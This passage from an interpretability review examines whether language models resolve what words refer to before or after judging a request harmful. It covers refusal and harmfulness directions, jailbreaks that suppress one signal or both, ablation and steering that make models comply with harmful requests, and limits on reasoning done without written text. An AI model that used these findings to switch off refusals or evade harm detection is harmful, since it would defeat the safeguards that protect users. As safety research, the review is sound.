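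The second step happens before the last line, so causal masking prevents it from depending on which variable the program will print. The model must therefore follow chains that may turn out to be irrelevant. The pretrained models in the box-swapping experiments instead kept the original links and redirected the lookup at the end.

Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the values of all the variables from the activation at the end of each line. Even at the best layer, the probes got only 31% of the assigned variables right. The researchers take this as a sign that the model tracks only the variables it needs for the answer. Another possible explanation, given causal masking, is that each value stays on its own line and no single activation contains them all.

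The step-by-step account is incomplete. In programs with four links, patching could not trace the value past the second assignment. The model also handled chains of up to 13 links, more than it could follow at one link per layer, so it must sometimes follow several links at once.

#### How the mechanism developed

For roughly the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer should be a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it learned to answer with the digit on the first or second line. This shortcut often worked, since long chains tended to start there. The model learned to follow chains only after about 14,000 steps, which eventually brought its accuracy above 99%.

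The trained model still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on the first line, the model mostly sends the digit to the final token immediately after layer 1, without passing it along the chain. In other programs, the slower mechanism overrides the shortcut. When Wu and colleagues made the programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy dropped sharply for answers on the first line but stayed high for the rest.

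This model therefore contains an early response based on position and a later one based on the referent, so training can produce the kind of arrangement that the parallel hypothesis proposes for harm. A chat model that learned early in training to refuse alarming words could likewise keep that response after learning to judge referents.

#### Program variables in other models

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* studies a small model trained only on such programs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a related mechanism in a model with few connections between its parts, which keeps track of whether the variable "current" is a set or a string. An attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that holds its value. When the variable is used later, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and retrieve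 the type.

In larger pretrained models, a probe may be able to read a program's answer many layers before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave 16 models short Python programs with single-digit answers. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the answer from the last token. They then patched the same activation into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and tested whether the remaining layers could produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, both tests first succeeded together an average of 10.7 layers after the probe first succeeded, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across the 16 models, the average delay ranged from 24% to 42% of model depth.

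The second test is stricter than normal use, where later layers can usually still access the program, so the delay may overstate how long the model needs. But the delay does vary meaningfully with the task. When the programs nested three function calls instead of one, the probe found the answer at a similar depth, but the share of programs in which the answer became usable fell from about 79% to 40%. The equivalent for the bottles would be a probe that detects bleach many layers before a harm judgment could use that information, or when no later layer can use it.

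### Who acts on whom

A model can link every name to the right person and still misjudge a request if it confuses who is doing what. "Tom is stalking Anna. Help Anna find out where Tom is" is a request to help a victim. If the first sentence is changed to "Anna is stalking Tom", it becomes a request to help a stalker, even though the words are the same and only their order differs. Linguists call these roles thematic roles, and they call the one who acts the agent and the one acted upon the patient.

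Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, none of which had been further trained as chat assistants. They reworded 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", in two ways. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the roles but changes the syntax, while "the author saved the lawyer" keeps the syntax but reverses the roles. In all four models, the original sentence's activation was closer to that of the sentence with reversed roles, whereas people judged the passive sentence to be closer.

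Overall similarity can miss information held in a small part of the activation. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to detect whether two sentences had the same agent and patient, using 12 sentence structures. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers that used some individual attention heads did much better. In BERT, a classifier that used only the attention weights of one head in layer 11 reached 79%, and in most structures this head attended more from the verb to the agent than to the patient. The researchers tested heads only in BERT and did not intervene on them, so it remains uncertain whether the model relies on this information.

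*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to conflict with this. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes with any of seven models, at any of the five depths tested. But these sentences were all active, so word order was enough to identify the agent. For more varied sentences, including passives, word positions described the activations much better than syntactic roles did.

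The two studies are therefore compatible. The activations at the full stop record well which word came where, and later layers could work out the roles from that record, but the roles themselves are hard to read there with a linear classifier. Models do use such structure. When McCoy and colleagues edited the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to attach "clever" to the lawyer, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

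Individual neurons may be a less reliable guide to semantic roles. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compared four very small models and found that switching off neurons associated with agents harmed performance in the smaller models but improved it in the larger ones.

The main risk for harm detection is that a probe at the full stop learns word order instead of roles. "Anna is being stalked by Tom" means the same as "Tom is stalking Anna", but its names come in the same order as in "Anna is stalking Tom". A probe trained only on active sentences could score perfectly in testing and then label the victim as the stalker when a user writes in the passive.

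### Depth of resolution

The layers in the table, given as percentages of each model's depth, range from a quarter of the way through the model to more than four-fifths, so models don't resolve all references at the same depth. Some figures give the first layer at which swapping an activation worked, while others give the layer at which it worked best or the location of the heads involved. The range for Trinley and colleagues covers five models and excludes OLMo-2-7B, for which they report conflicting layers. Only Chen and colleagues measured both the layer at which the answer became readable and the layer at which the model could use it.

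| Reference | Study and model | Readable | Causally effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun settled by a later word | Yamakoshi and colleagues: ALBERT | Not measured | From 50% at the pronoun and 75% at the names |
| Pronoun matched to a person in the context | Trinley and colleagues: five decoders | Not measured | Strongest at 24–75%, depending on the model |
| Two people as "them" | Dang and colleagues: Qwen3-1.7B | Not measured | 54–75% for formation heads, 82% for selection heads |
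| Variable in a chain | Wu and colleagues: 12-layer model | Values of all variables not reliably readable at any layer | 50–75% along the chain, 83% at the variable in the last line |
| Answer to a short program | Chen and colleagues: Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | About 38% of the model's depth before it is usable | About 38% of the model's depth after it is readable |
| Subject and object of an active sentence | McCoy and colleagues: seven decoders | At all five depths tested, from the first layer | Not measured in this test |
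| Agent and patient across sentence structures | Denning and colleagues: BERT | 92% for the best attention head | Not measured |

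## What information a given layer can use, and the evidence from two-step lookup

A harm signal can use a resolved reference only if the result has already reached the layer and position where the signal forms. This rules out some orders of events without an experiment.

### The depth limit

Each layer computes its additions to the residual stream from the output of the layer below. The activation at position t after layer l therefore depends only on the activations at positions 1 to t after layer l−1, which depend on earlier layers in the same way, down to the tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes the hidden paths through a model as going only "up" or "right".

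Suppose a 32-layer model resolves "it" to the bleach at position 50, after layer 20. The table shows which harm readings could use that result.

| Harm reading | Can it use the result? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, position 50 | No | Layer 12 runs before layer 20 |
| Layer 12, position 60 | No | Attention in layer 12 reaches only activations after layer 11 |
| Layer 21, position 60 | Yes | Attention in layer 21 can copy the result from position 50 |
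| Layer 30, position 40 | No | Causal masking hides position 50 from position 40 |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. Position 60 comes later in the text, but layer 12 still cannot use anything that first appears after layer 20.

The one exception is that the model may resolve the same reference again at position 60, and in fewer layers, for example because the words in between have made the referent clearer. If the bleach is identifiable at position 60 after layer 9, a harm reading at layer 12 can use it. Because the limit applies to each copy of the result separately, a researcher has to search the lower layers at every position up to the harm signal's to show that the signal came too early to use the referent. This includes positions after the one where the referent first became identifiable.

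Prakash and colleagues found that in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the last token held the name of the drink only after layer 56 of 80. If a harm judgment at that token depends on the same kind of retrieval, the model has only the remaining 24 layers in which to judge the contents and prepare a refusal.

A longer prompt barely relaxes the limit. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the longest chain of elementary operations that a standard transformer can perform without passing through text as

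depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each activation vector and S the number of tokens. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. With 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 entries and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 80 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 6,560 steps. Doubling the length of the prompt adds only 80 more. The model gets many more positions to work at, but hardly any more steps in sequence.

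### Harm as a two-step lookup

The request "Fill the children's cups with the stuff that whitens shirts" doesn't mention anything dangerous by name. To recognize the harm, a model has to work out that the description refers to bleach and that bleach is poisonous. Researchers have studied this two-step structure using factual prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model first has to identify John Lennon, called the bridge entity, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono.

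The studies measured neither harm nor refusal, so their results apply to harm only by analogy. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because a factual question requires one particular name and a harm judgment may need only a rough sense that the object is dangerous.

The analogy fits the shirt-whitening request better than the bottle request. When the prompt contains the word "bleach", the model can look up the hazard at that word, in early layers, without knowing which bottle the user will mention. A later lookup could then retrieve the liquid together with its hazard. Resolving the reference late is less of a problem in that case, because the hazard lookup, normally the second step, has already happened. When the prompt only describes the liquid, it has no such word at which the model can look up the hazard early.

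### When the first lookup finishes too late

The depth limit suggests one way a two-step lookup could fail. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a model that stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10. By the time the model identifies John Lennon in layer 20, the layer that could supply his spouse has already run.

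In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure in six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-step questions and discarded those that a model could still answer with part of the wording removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model might be answering them without the first lookup. To find out which entity an activation encoded, they used Patchscopes, which inserts the activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it.

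At the word "Imagine", where the description ends, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. In all six models, for correctly answered questions, the bridge entity appeared there at a lower average layer than the answer did at the last token. The averages were 7.7 and 16.9 in LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, but much closer in LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, at 27.1 and 30.7. These averages cover only the cases in which Patchscopes worked, so the two figures for a model don't come from exactly the same questions.

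Biran and colleagues then examined questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. If the models failed because they resolved the bridge entity too late, it should appear at higher layers in the failures than in the successes. It did in four of the six models, most clearly in LLaMA 3 8B (layer 11.9 in failures and 8.9 in successes), but it appeared at slightly lower layers in the other two.

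Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention called back-patching. They saved an activation from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in a lower layer. This gets around the depth limit because the lower layers can now use a result that is normally computed after they have run. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

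That range overstates what back-patching could do in practice. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of higher and lower layers, and the researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair worked, without a rule for choosing the pair in advance. Still, the model's weights were the same in both runs, so the repaired answers show that the model already contained the necessary knowledge but did not use it correctly in a single pass.

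In small models trained for multi-step lookup, the order of the steps closely follows the order of the layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model on invented facts, such as who instructs whom, then asked it questions with up to four steps. They swapped activations at the last token between questions that differed in just one bridge entity. Changing the first entity mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth mattered in higher layers. On the larger of their two datasets, four-step questions needed 100 times as many training examples as two-step ones.

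Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow with the number of steps k, if the model's attention pattern does not depend on which entity the question is about:

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where p is the number of bits of precision, d the vector length and H the number of attention heads. The bound is very weak for real models. With 16 bits and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (768 entries and 12 heads), the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem would allow a single layer to handle a million steps. The patching results are much better evidence that depth matters at four.

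### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Patchscopes analysis on questions with up to four steps, using GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They found that the final answer often appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge entity, which they call layer-order inversion. On four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer first appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the question's subject at layer 5.6. Among questions where Patchscopes found both entities, the answer came first in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions.

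The averages for two-step questions showed no inversion, which agrees with *Hopping Too Late*. GPT-J's averages for four-step questions showed none either, with the first bridge entity appearing at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5. Patchscopes is also noisy in shallow layers, where it tends to produce common names, such as countries and cities, that can match the right entity by chance. When Liu and colleagues removed outputs that had little to do with the question, the inversion in Llama 3 8B remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8.

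Because of the depth limit, an answer present after layer 4 cannot have come from a bridge entity that first formed after layer 5. So if the inversion is real, either Patchscopes missed an earlier copy of the bridge entity or the model reached the answer some other way. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation. They propose that shallow layers recall many facts loosely associated with the words so far, including likely answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. To test whether the early recall matters, they disrupted shallow activations at the last few tokens. This strongly affected GPT-J's answers but affected those of Llama 3 8B, the more capable model, much less.

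For harm, the equivalent would be a signal that responds to which words appear together. "Stuff that whitens shirts" next to "children's cups" might raise a harm signal in layer 4 through association, before the model has identified bleach. A more reliable signal could follow once it has. The parallel hypothesis predicts this pattern. Because association alone could produce an early harm signal, finding one for a request with no alarming words does not prove that the model resolved the reference early.

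### A referent in the wrong form

Even when the bridge entity is resolved in time, the higher layers may be unable to use it. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned both facts but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately where Russ's spouse was born.

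The depth limit alone does not explain this. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should have been around 50% or higher. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but accuracy stayed near chance.

They suggest that the problem is how the model represents the bridge entity, Hay. The model learns to produce "Hay" as output when it learns who Russ's spouse is, but sees "Hay" as input when it learns where Hay was born. A representation suited to producing the word may not work for looking up another fact about Hay.

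*Hopping Too Late* reports a result that fits this idea. In LLaMA 2 13B, the researchers could almost never recover the bridge entity from higher-layer activations at the end of the description unless they inserted those activations after the final layer, where the model converts activations into output words. But back-patching repaired many failures, so some representations of the bridge entity work as inputs to lower layers.

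In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar explanation in an 8-layer model that they trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and many two-step questions. The model learned to answer new questions if their second fact had served as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared in training only on its own, accuracy remained near chance, even though the model had learned the fact. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly in both cases.

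The reason seems to be that the upper layers had learned to turn an answer into output, which is all they have to do for a single fact because the lower layers find the answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that a linear formula almost exactly reproduced this conversion for single facts, but not what the same layers did in two-step questions. They then trained a looped version of the model, which runs one block of four layers twice, so the block has to take its own output as input. The looped version reached 97% and 84% on the two kinds of question that the standard model had failed. On questions in ordinary language, a looped model of the same type reached 79% and 66%.

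The same problem could affect safety. A model may learn that bleach is poisonous from texts that name bleach, then fail to use this knowledge when a prompt only describes bleach. A probe would find "bleach" in the activations well before the layers that judge harm, but the harm signal would still not respond. The model would behave as if it read only the words, even though the order of its layers alone would suggest referent-first behaviour.

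### How much models can do without writing

In other experiments, models did combine two facts in a single pass. Balesni and colleagues paired an invented first fact with a real second one, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and the name of its creator. Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% when asked only for the real fact. Accuracy was also above chance when both facts were in the prompt. The bottle request falls between these cases, because the bottle's contents are in the prompt, while the fact that bleach is poisonous comes from training.

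More capable models do better at two-step lookup. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions about facts they had already learned and required them to answer immediately.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four steps. Gemini 3 Pro's results are somewhat uncertain because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted responses that visibly used reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so the table probably understates what current models can do.

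When testing Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Repeating the question worked about as well in models where Greenblatt could test it. Neither addition gives the model more layers, so the benefit must come from work done in parallel at the extra positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that DeepSeek V3 spreads its intermediate results across such filler tokens, and that these results appear in the same order through the layers as they do without the filler.

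Lookups within the prompt can be much easier than recalling facts, at least for strong models. When Greenblatt supplied tables with all the necessary facts and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on prompts that gave three people's birth years, then said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. Most models did little better than guessing among the three years when asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These models almost never failed when the prompt stated the year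 directly.

### Writing the referent down

Written reasoning removes both obstacles. When a model writes "the stuff that whitens shirts is bleach", the word "bleach" enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. In the 32-layer example, a harm reading at layer 12 could then respond to a referent that first appeared at layer 20. The word also arrives as ordinary input, the same form it had in the training text that taught the model about bleach's hazards. Back-patching artificially achieves something similar, but it reuses the activation unchanged, while writing turns it back into a word.

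Writing out the reasoning has a large effect on two-step questions. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on invented facts performed at chance when they answered directly, but did well when they reasoned step by step. *Omanic* (2026) reports a smaller gap for multi-step questions in general. Models that knew every individual fact still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning. Writing out the steps reduced errors at each step, although models still made more errors on later steps than on earlier ones.

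Later layers' results reach the early layers only through the text the model writes. If the model writes "I'll use that one", layer 12 still gets no word for bleach. If it names the wrong liquid, the early layers get the wrong name. Even if it names bleach, it may not refuse, since agents sometimes describe a hazard and carry on.

Some newer designs can send information from the top layers back to the bottom layers without writing it out as text. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds its top-layer activation into the next step together with the word it just produced. The bottom layers could then use a referent resolved at an earlier step, even if it does not appear in the reply. Versions with 1 billion parameters matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text.

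Looped models, which run the same layers several times, also change what a layer number means. If a model runs 24 layers twice, layer 12 in the second round is the 36th to run and can use a referent resolved at layer 20 in the first. Sheffield and colleagues note reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have a looped design. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The depth limit still holds within a pass of a looped model if researchers number the layers in the order they run.

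## Where harmfulness and refusal are encoded

The experiments on reference used harmless prompts about people, drinks and boxes. Researchers studying refusal first asked whether a chat model's refusals depend on a single feature that they could find and remove.

### From one direction to two

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared models' average activations on harmful and harmless prompts and found a feature called the refusal direction. Removing it barely changed the largest models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

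This method cannot show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or both, because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and accepted nearly all the harmless ones. With the vector added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The vector may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then justified with a typical reason.

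Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared the activations for these requests with two clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of accepted harmless requests. At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harm, so an accepted harmful request was closer to the harmful cluster. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused, so the same request was closer to the accepted cluster. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of request grouped by harm in every model only at the instruction's last token.

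The template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues deleted those after the instruction, models refused harmful requests much less often.

The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the clusters, which is that the activations at the last template token still represent harm, but with some mistakes. A model that accepts a harmful request may have misjudged it as harmless by then. To rule this out, they needed a test in which harm and refusal lead to different outputs.

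### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by the same subtraction of averages, but at the instruction's last token. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the two by refusals alone. They therefore placed each request inside a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could and "No" otherwise. They illustrate the results with two requests.

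| The user wants to | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm, while the refusal direction leads to "No" in both cases. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.1, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

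One objection is that "No" answers the question here, whereas a model that refused would not answer it. A refusal direction that produces only "No" has therefore arguably not caused a refusal. Zhao and colleagues reply that the direction promotes words that models use when refusing, and that it is named for what it usually does. They expect that if the model were not limited to two fixed answers, steering would sometimes make it decline and sometimes make it say something like "No".

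The objection barely weakens the claim about the harmfulness direction, because adding that direction changes "No" to "Certainly", the opposite of what a push towards refusal words would do. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. A vector that made the cake seem harmful but promoted the word "No" even more strongly would give the same result. Neutral answers such as "1" and "2" would remove this ambiguity.

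Still, the test suggests that refusal depends on harmfulness more than the reverse. Adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals, but adding the refusal direction doesn't clearly make a request seem harmful to the model. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

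The harmfulness direction varies between types of risk more than the refusal direction does, so one computed mainly from requests about hacking or fraud may respond weakly to poisoning in the bottle request. A direction read at the instruction's last token can also partly reflect which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the ending token explained the harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs, consistent with a difference in how the harmful and harmless instructions ended. After removing the ending token's effect, the readings of identically trained models still correlated at 0.74 for most training recipes, so the direction also reflects something other than the ending token. The two bottle requests avoid this problem because they end with the same token.

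### Middle layers and late layers

The separation between harm and refusal also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harm and refusal directions at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12, moved apart over layers 20 to 28, and were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. These results show where the two signals become distinct, but both may first appear much earlier.

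At layer 27, three kinds of successful jailbreak affected the harm and refusal signals differently. Prompts that gave the model a new persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Prompts that an automated attacker had reworded suppressed the harm signal, and the model complied even though its refusal signal was still active. Prompts that disguised the request as code suppressed both signals.

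Chua and colleagues then measured harm and refusal over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Both signals returned strongly for the first two kinds of attack and weakly for the code attack. A model can therefore fail to detect the harm in a prompt but detect it while writing the reply. This could be because the reply states something that the prompt only implied, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

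Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. They paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and used translations in six languages. A probe identified a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1 but only 40% at layer 11. At layer 11, the harm directions for different languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

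The harm signal in these layers therefore doesn't depend on how a word is spelled. It could still depend on the meanings of individual words, since the Hindi and English words for bleach refer to the same liquid. If so, the signal would be about equally strong for both bottle requests.

Kompella and Mahajan computed the refusal direction by comparing replies in which the model refused with those in which it complied. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The difference between refusing and complying also grew with depth, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. Part of this growth may only reflect the size of the activations, which are unusually large at layer 18. But layer 18 also stood out in a separate estimate of each component's contribution to refusal. There,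 the specialised subnetworks (the model's version of the MLP) pushed strongly towards refusal, and attention pushed against it almost as strongly.

The two studies seem to disagree about the middle layers, where Chua and colleagues found the harm and refusal directions closest together. This is probably because the studies computed the directions differently. Chua and colleagues used the same harmful and harmless prompts for both directions and changed only the token position. At layer 12, both positions may carry a general difference between the two sets of prompts, which would make the directions similar. Kompella and Mahajan based their refusal direction on what the model did, so it shares less with the harm direction to begin with.

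Steering roughly shows where Sarvam-30B uses the harm signal. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful prompts that the model had answered and added the harm direction at one layer for every token of a new reply. (Adding it in a single pass had no lasting effect.) The model refused 87% of the prompts when they steered at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Another run at layer 10 gave 65%, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the drop above layer 10 is large. The layers that turn harm into refusal therefore probably start using the harm signal before layer 12.

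### When harm is readable but the model complies

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some of their 32 layers to save computation. They trained a harm probe at each layer on the last token of the prompt. At layer 16, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.946, meaning it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. But of 200 harmful prompts, 62 showed a clear harm signal at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

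To test whether later layers could change the outcome, Li and Harris switched a single later layer on or off while the model processed the prompt. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and restoring a layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals stayed the same. A single later layer can therefore decide the outcome after harm is readable, but only in rare cases.

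Restoring layers across many prompts had a larger effect. On a set of jailbreaks, one layer-skipping model gave harmful answers 41.67% of the time. Running all the skipped layers while the model read the prompt cut this to 9.6%, while running them only as it wrote the answer cut it to 36.4%. In a further test that restored one layer at a time while the model read the prompt, restoring either layer 18 or layer 20 cut the rate from 50.0% to 21.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Much of the processing that leads to refusal therefore happens before the first word of the reply, in layers just above the one where the probe detected harm so well.

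Li and Harris also patched a single activation between two prompts. One asked for a tutorial on repairing security flaws in login systems, and the other asked how to exploit them. They copied the last token's activation at layer 16 from the harmful prompt into the harmless one. The model began by saying it could not provide tutorials, but then outlined the repairs anyway. A random vector of the same size did not cause this. The patch resembles the one proposed for the bottle requests, and it suggests that by layer 16 the last token already carries something that favours refusal. However, this is only one example, and the two prompts used different words.

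### A harm signal that grows with depth

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, propose that harm builds up gradually as the model works out what the user intends. They measured how closely the last token's activation h(l) at each layer aligned with a harm direction v(l):

p(l) = h(l)·v(l) / (|h(l)| |v(l)|), where v(l) ∝ S(l)⁻¹(μ_harm(l) − μ_safe(l)).

μ_harm and μ_safe are the average activations for harmful and safe prompts, and S measures how much activations vary within each group. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose to at least 0.4 in the late layers. For harmless prompts, it stayed near zero on average.

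The researchers support this pattern with a proposition that explains very little. They assume that the average value for harmful prompts rises with depth, which is also their conclusion, so the only evidence for the rise is the measurements. For harmless prompts, they assume only that the values remain bounded, which is always true of a cosine and does not imply their conclusion that the values average about zero.

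The measurements are also harder to interpret than they look. Because the researchers fitted a new direction at each layer, the rising curve could mean that harmful and harmless prompts become easier to separate, without any one signal growing. They also trained a classifier on the shape of each prompt's curve. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 86 to 89 with the fitted directions and 77 to 80 with random ones, so much of its success must come from general differences between the prompts.

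In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal for jailbreaks crossed the researchers' threshold at layer 7.4 on average, compared with layer 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the pattern for jailbreaks to intent that the prompt reveals step by step. But if the curve tracked the discovery of hidden intent, jailbreaks should become detectable later than direct requests. An early response to typical jailbreak wording would explain the result better.

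An intervention on 200 jailbreak prompts that models would normally refuse provides stronger evidence about the middle layers. Removing the harm direction at the layer where the curve rose fastest, typically between layers 14 and 18, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 reduced the rate only to 89.0% and 88.0%, respectively. The middle-layer signal thus contributes to refusal, but the model still refused most of the prompts without it.

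### Harm before written reasoning

Reasoning models can write out their reasoning before they decide whether to refuse. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* separates three vectors in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The first is a harmfulness vector that captures the model's response before it deliberates. The second represents whether the written reasoning is consistent with the prompt, and the third is a standard refusal vector.

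Steering with the harmfulness vector changed behaviour smoothly, though strong steering also damaged the model's abilities. The refusal vector separated the two classes best but worked poorly for steering because it made the model deliberate endlessly. The consistency vector affected how much the model relied on its reasoning. Decreasing it made the model comply abruptly, while increasing it led to self-doubt and repeated loops of reasoning. Combining this steering with harmless reasoning written for the model made it comply with harmful requests for which neither method alone was enough.

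In such a model, refusal may depend both on an early harm signal and on whether later reasoning overrides it. Only the early signal is relevant to whether the model judges harm before or after resolving what words refer to within a single pass.

### Comparing the depths

The next table expresses the depths as percentages of each model's layers, beginning with the reference experiments.

| Event | Study and model | Depth |
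|---|---|---|
| Described entity becomes readable | Biran and colleagues: LLaMA 3 8B, correct answers | 28% on average |
| Link between entity and attribute is strongest | Dai and colleagues: Llama3-8B-Instruct | About 47% |
| Name of the drink reaches the last token | Prakash and colleagues: Llama-3-70B-Instruct | After 70% |
| Harm signal begins to rise | Mohammad and Bayazıt: Llama-3.1-8B | About 25% |
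| Removing harm reduces refusal most, among the layers tested | Mohammad and Bayazıt: Llama-3.1-8B | Typically 44–56% |
| Harm probe reaches an AUROC of 0.946 | Li and Harris: model based on Llama-3-8B | 50% |
| Harm directions nearly coincide across languages | Kompella and Mahajan: Sarvam-30B | 58% |
| Harm and refusal directions move apart | Chua and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B | 63–88% |
| Largest contributions for and against refusal | Kompella and Mahajan: Sarvam-30B | Last layer |

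The answer depends on which reference experiment one uses. LLaMA 3 8B identified an entity from its description at 28% of its depth, well before the layer where Li and Harris could read harm accurately. That would leave time for the model to resolve the referent before judging harm. But Llama-3-70B retrieved the name of a drink only after 70% of its depth. The harm signal would then come too early to depend on that name, which would favour the view that the model judges harm from the surface wording first.

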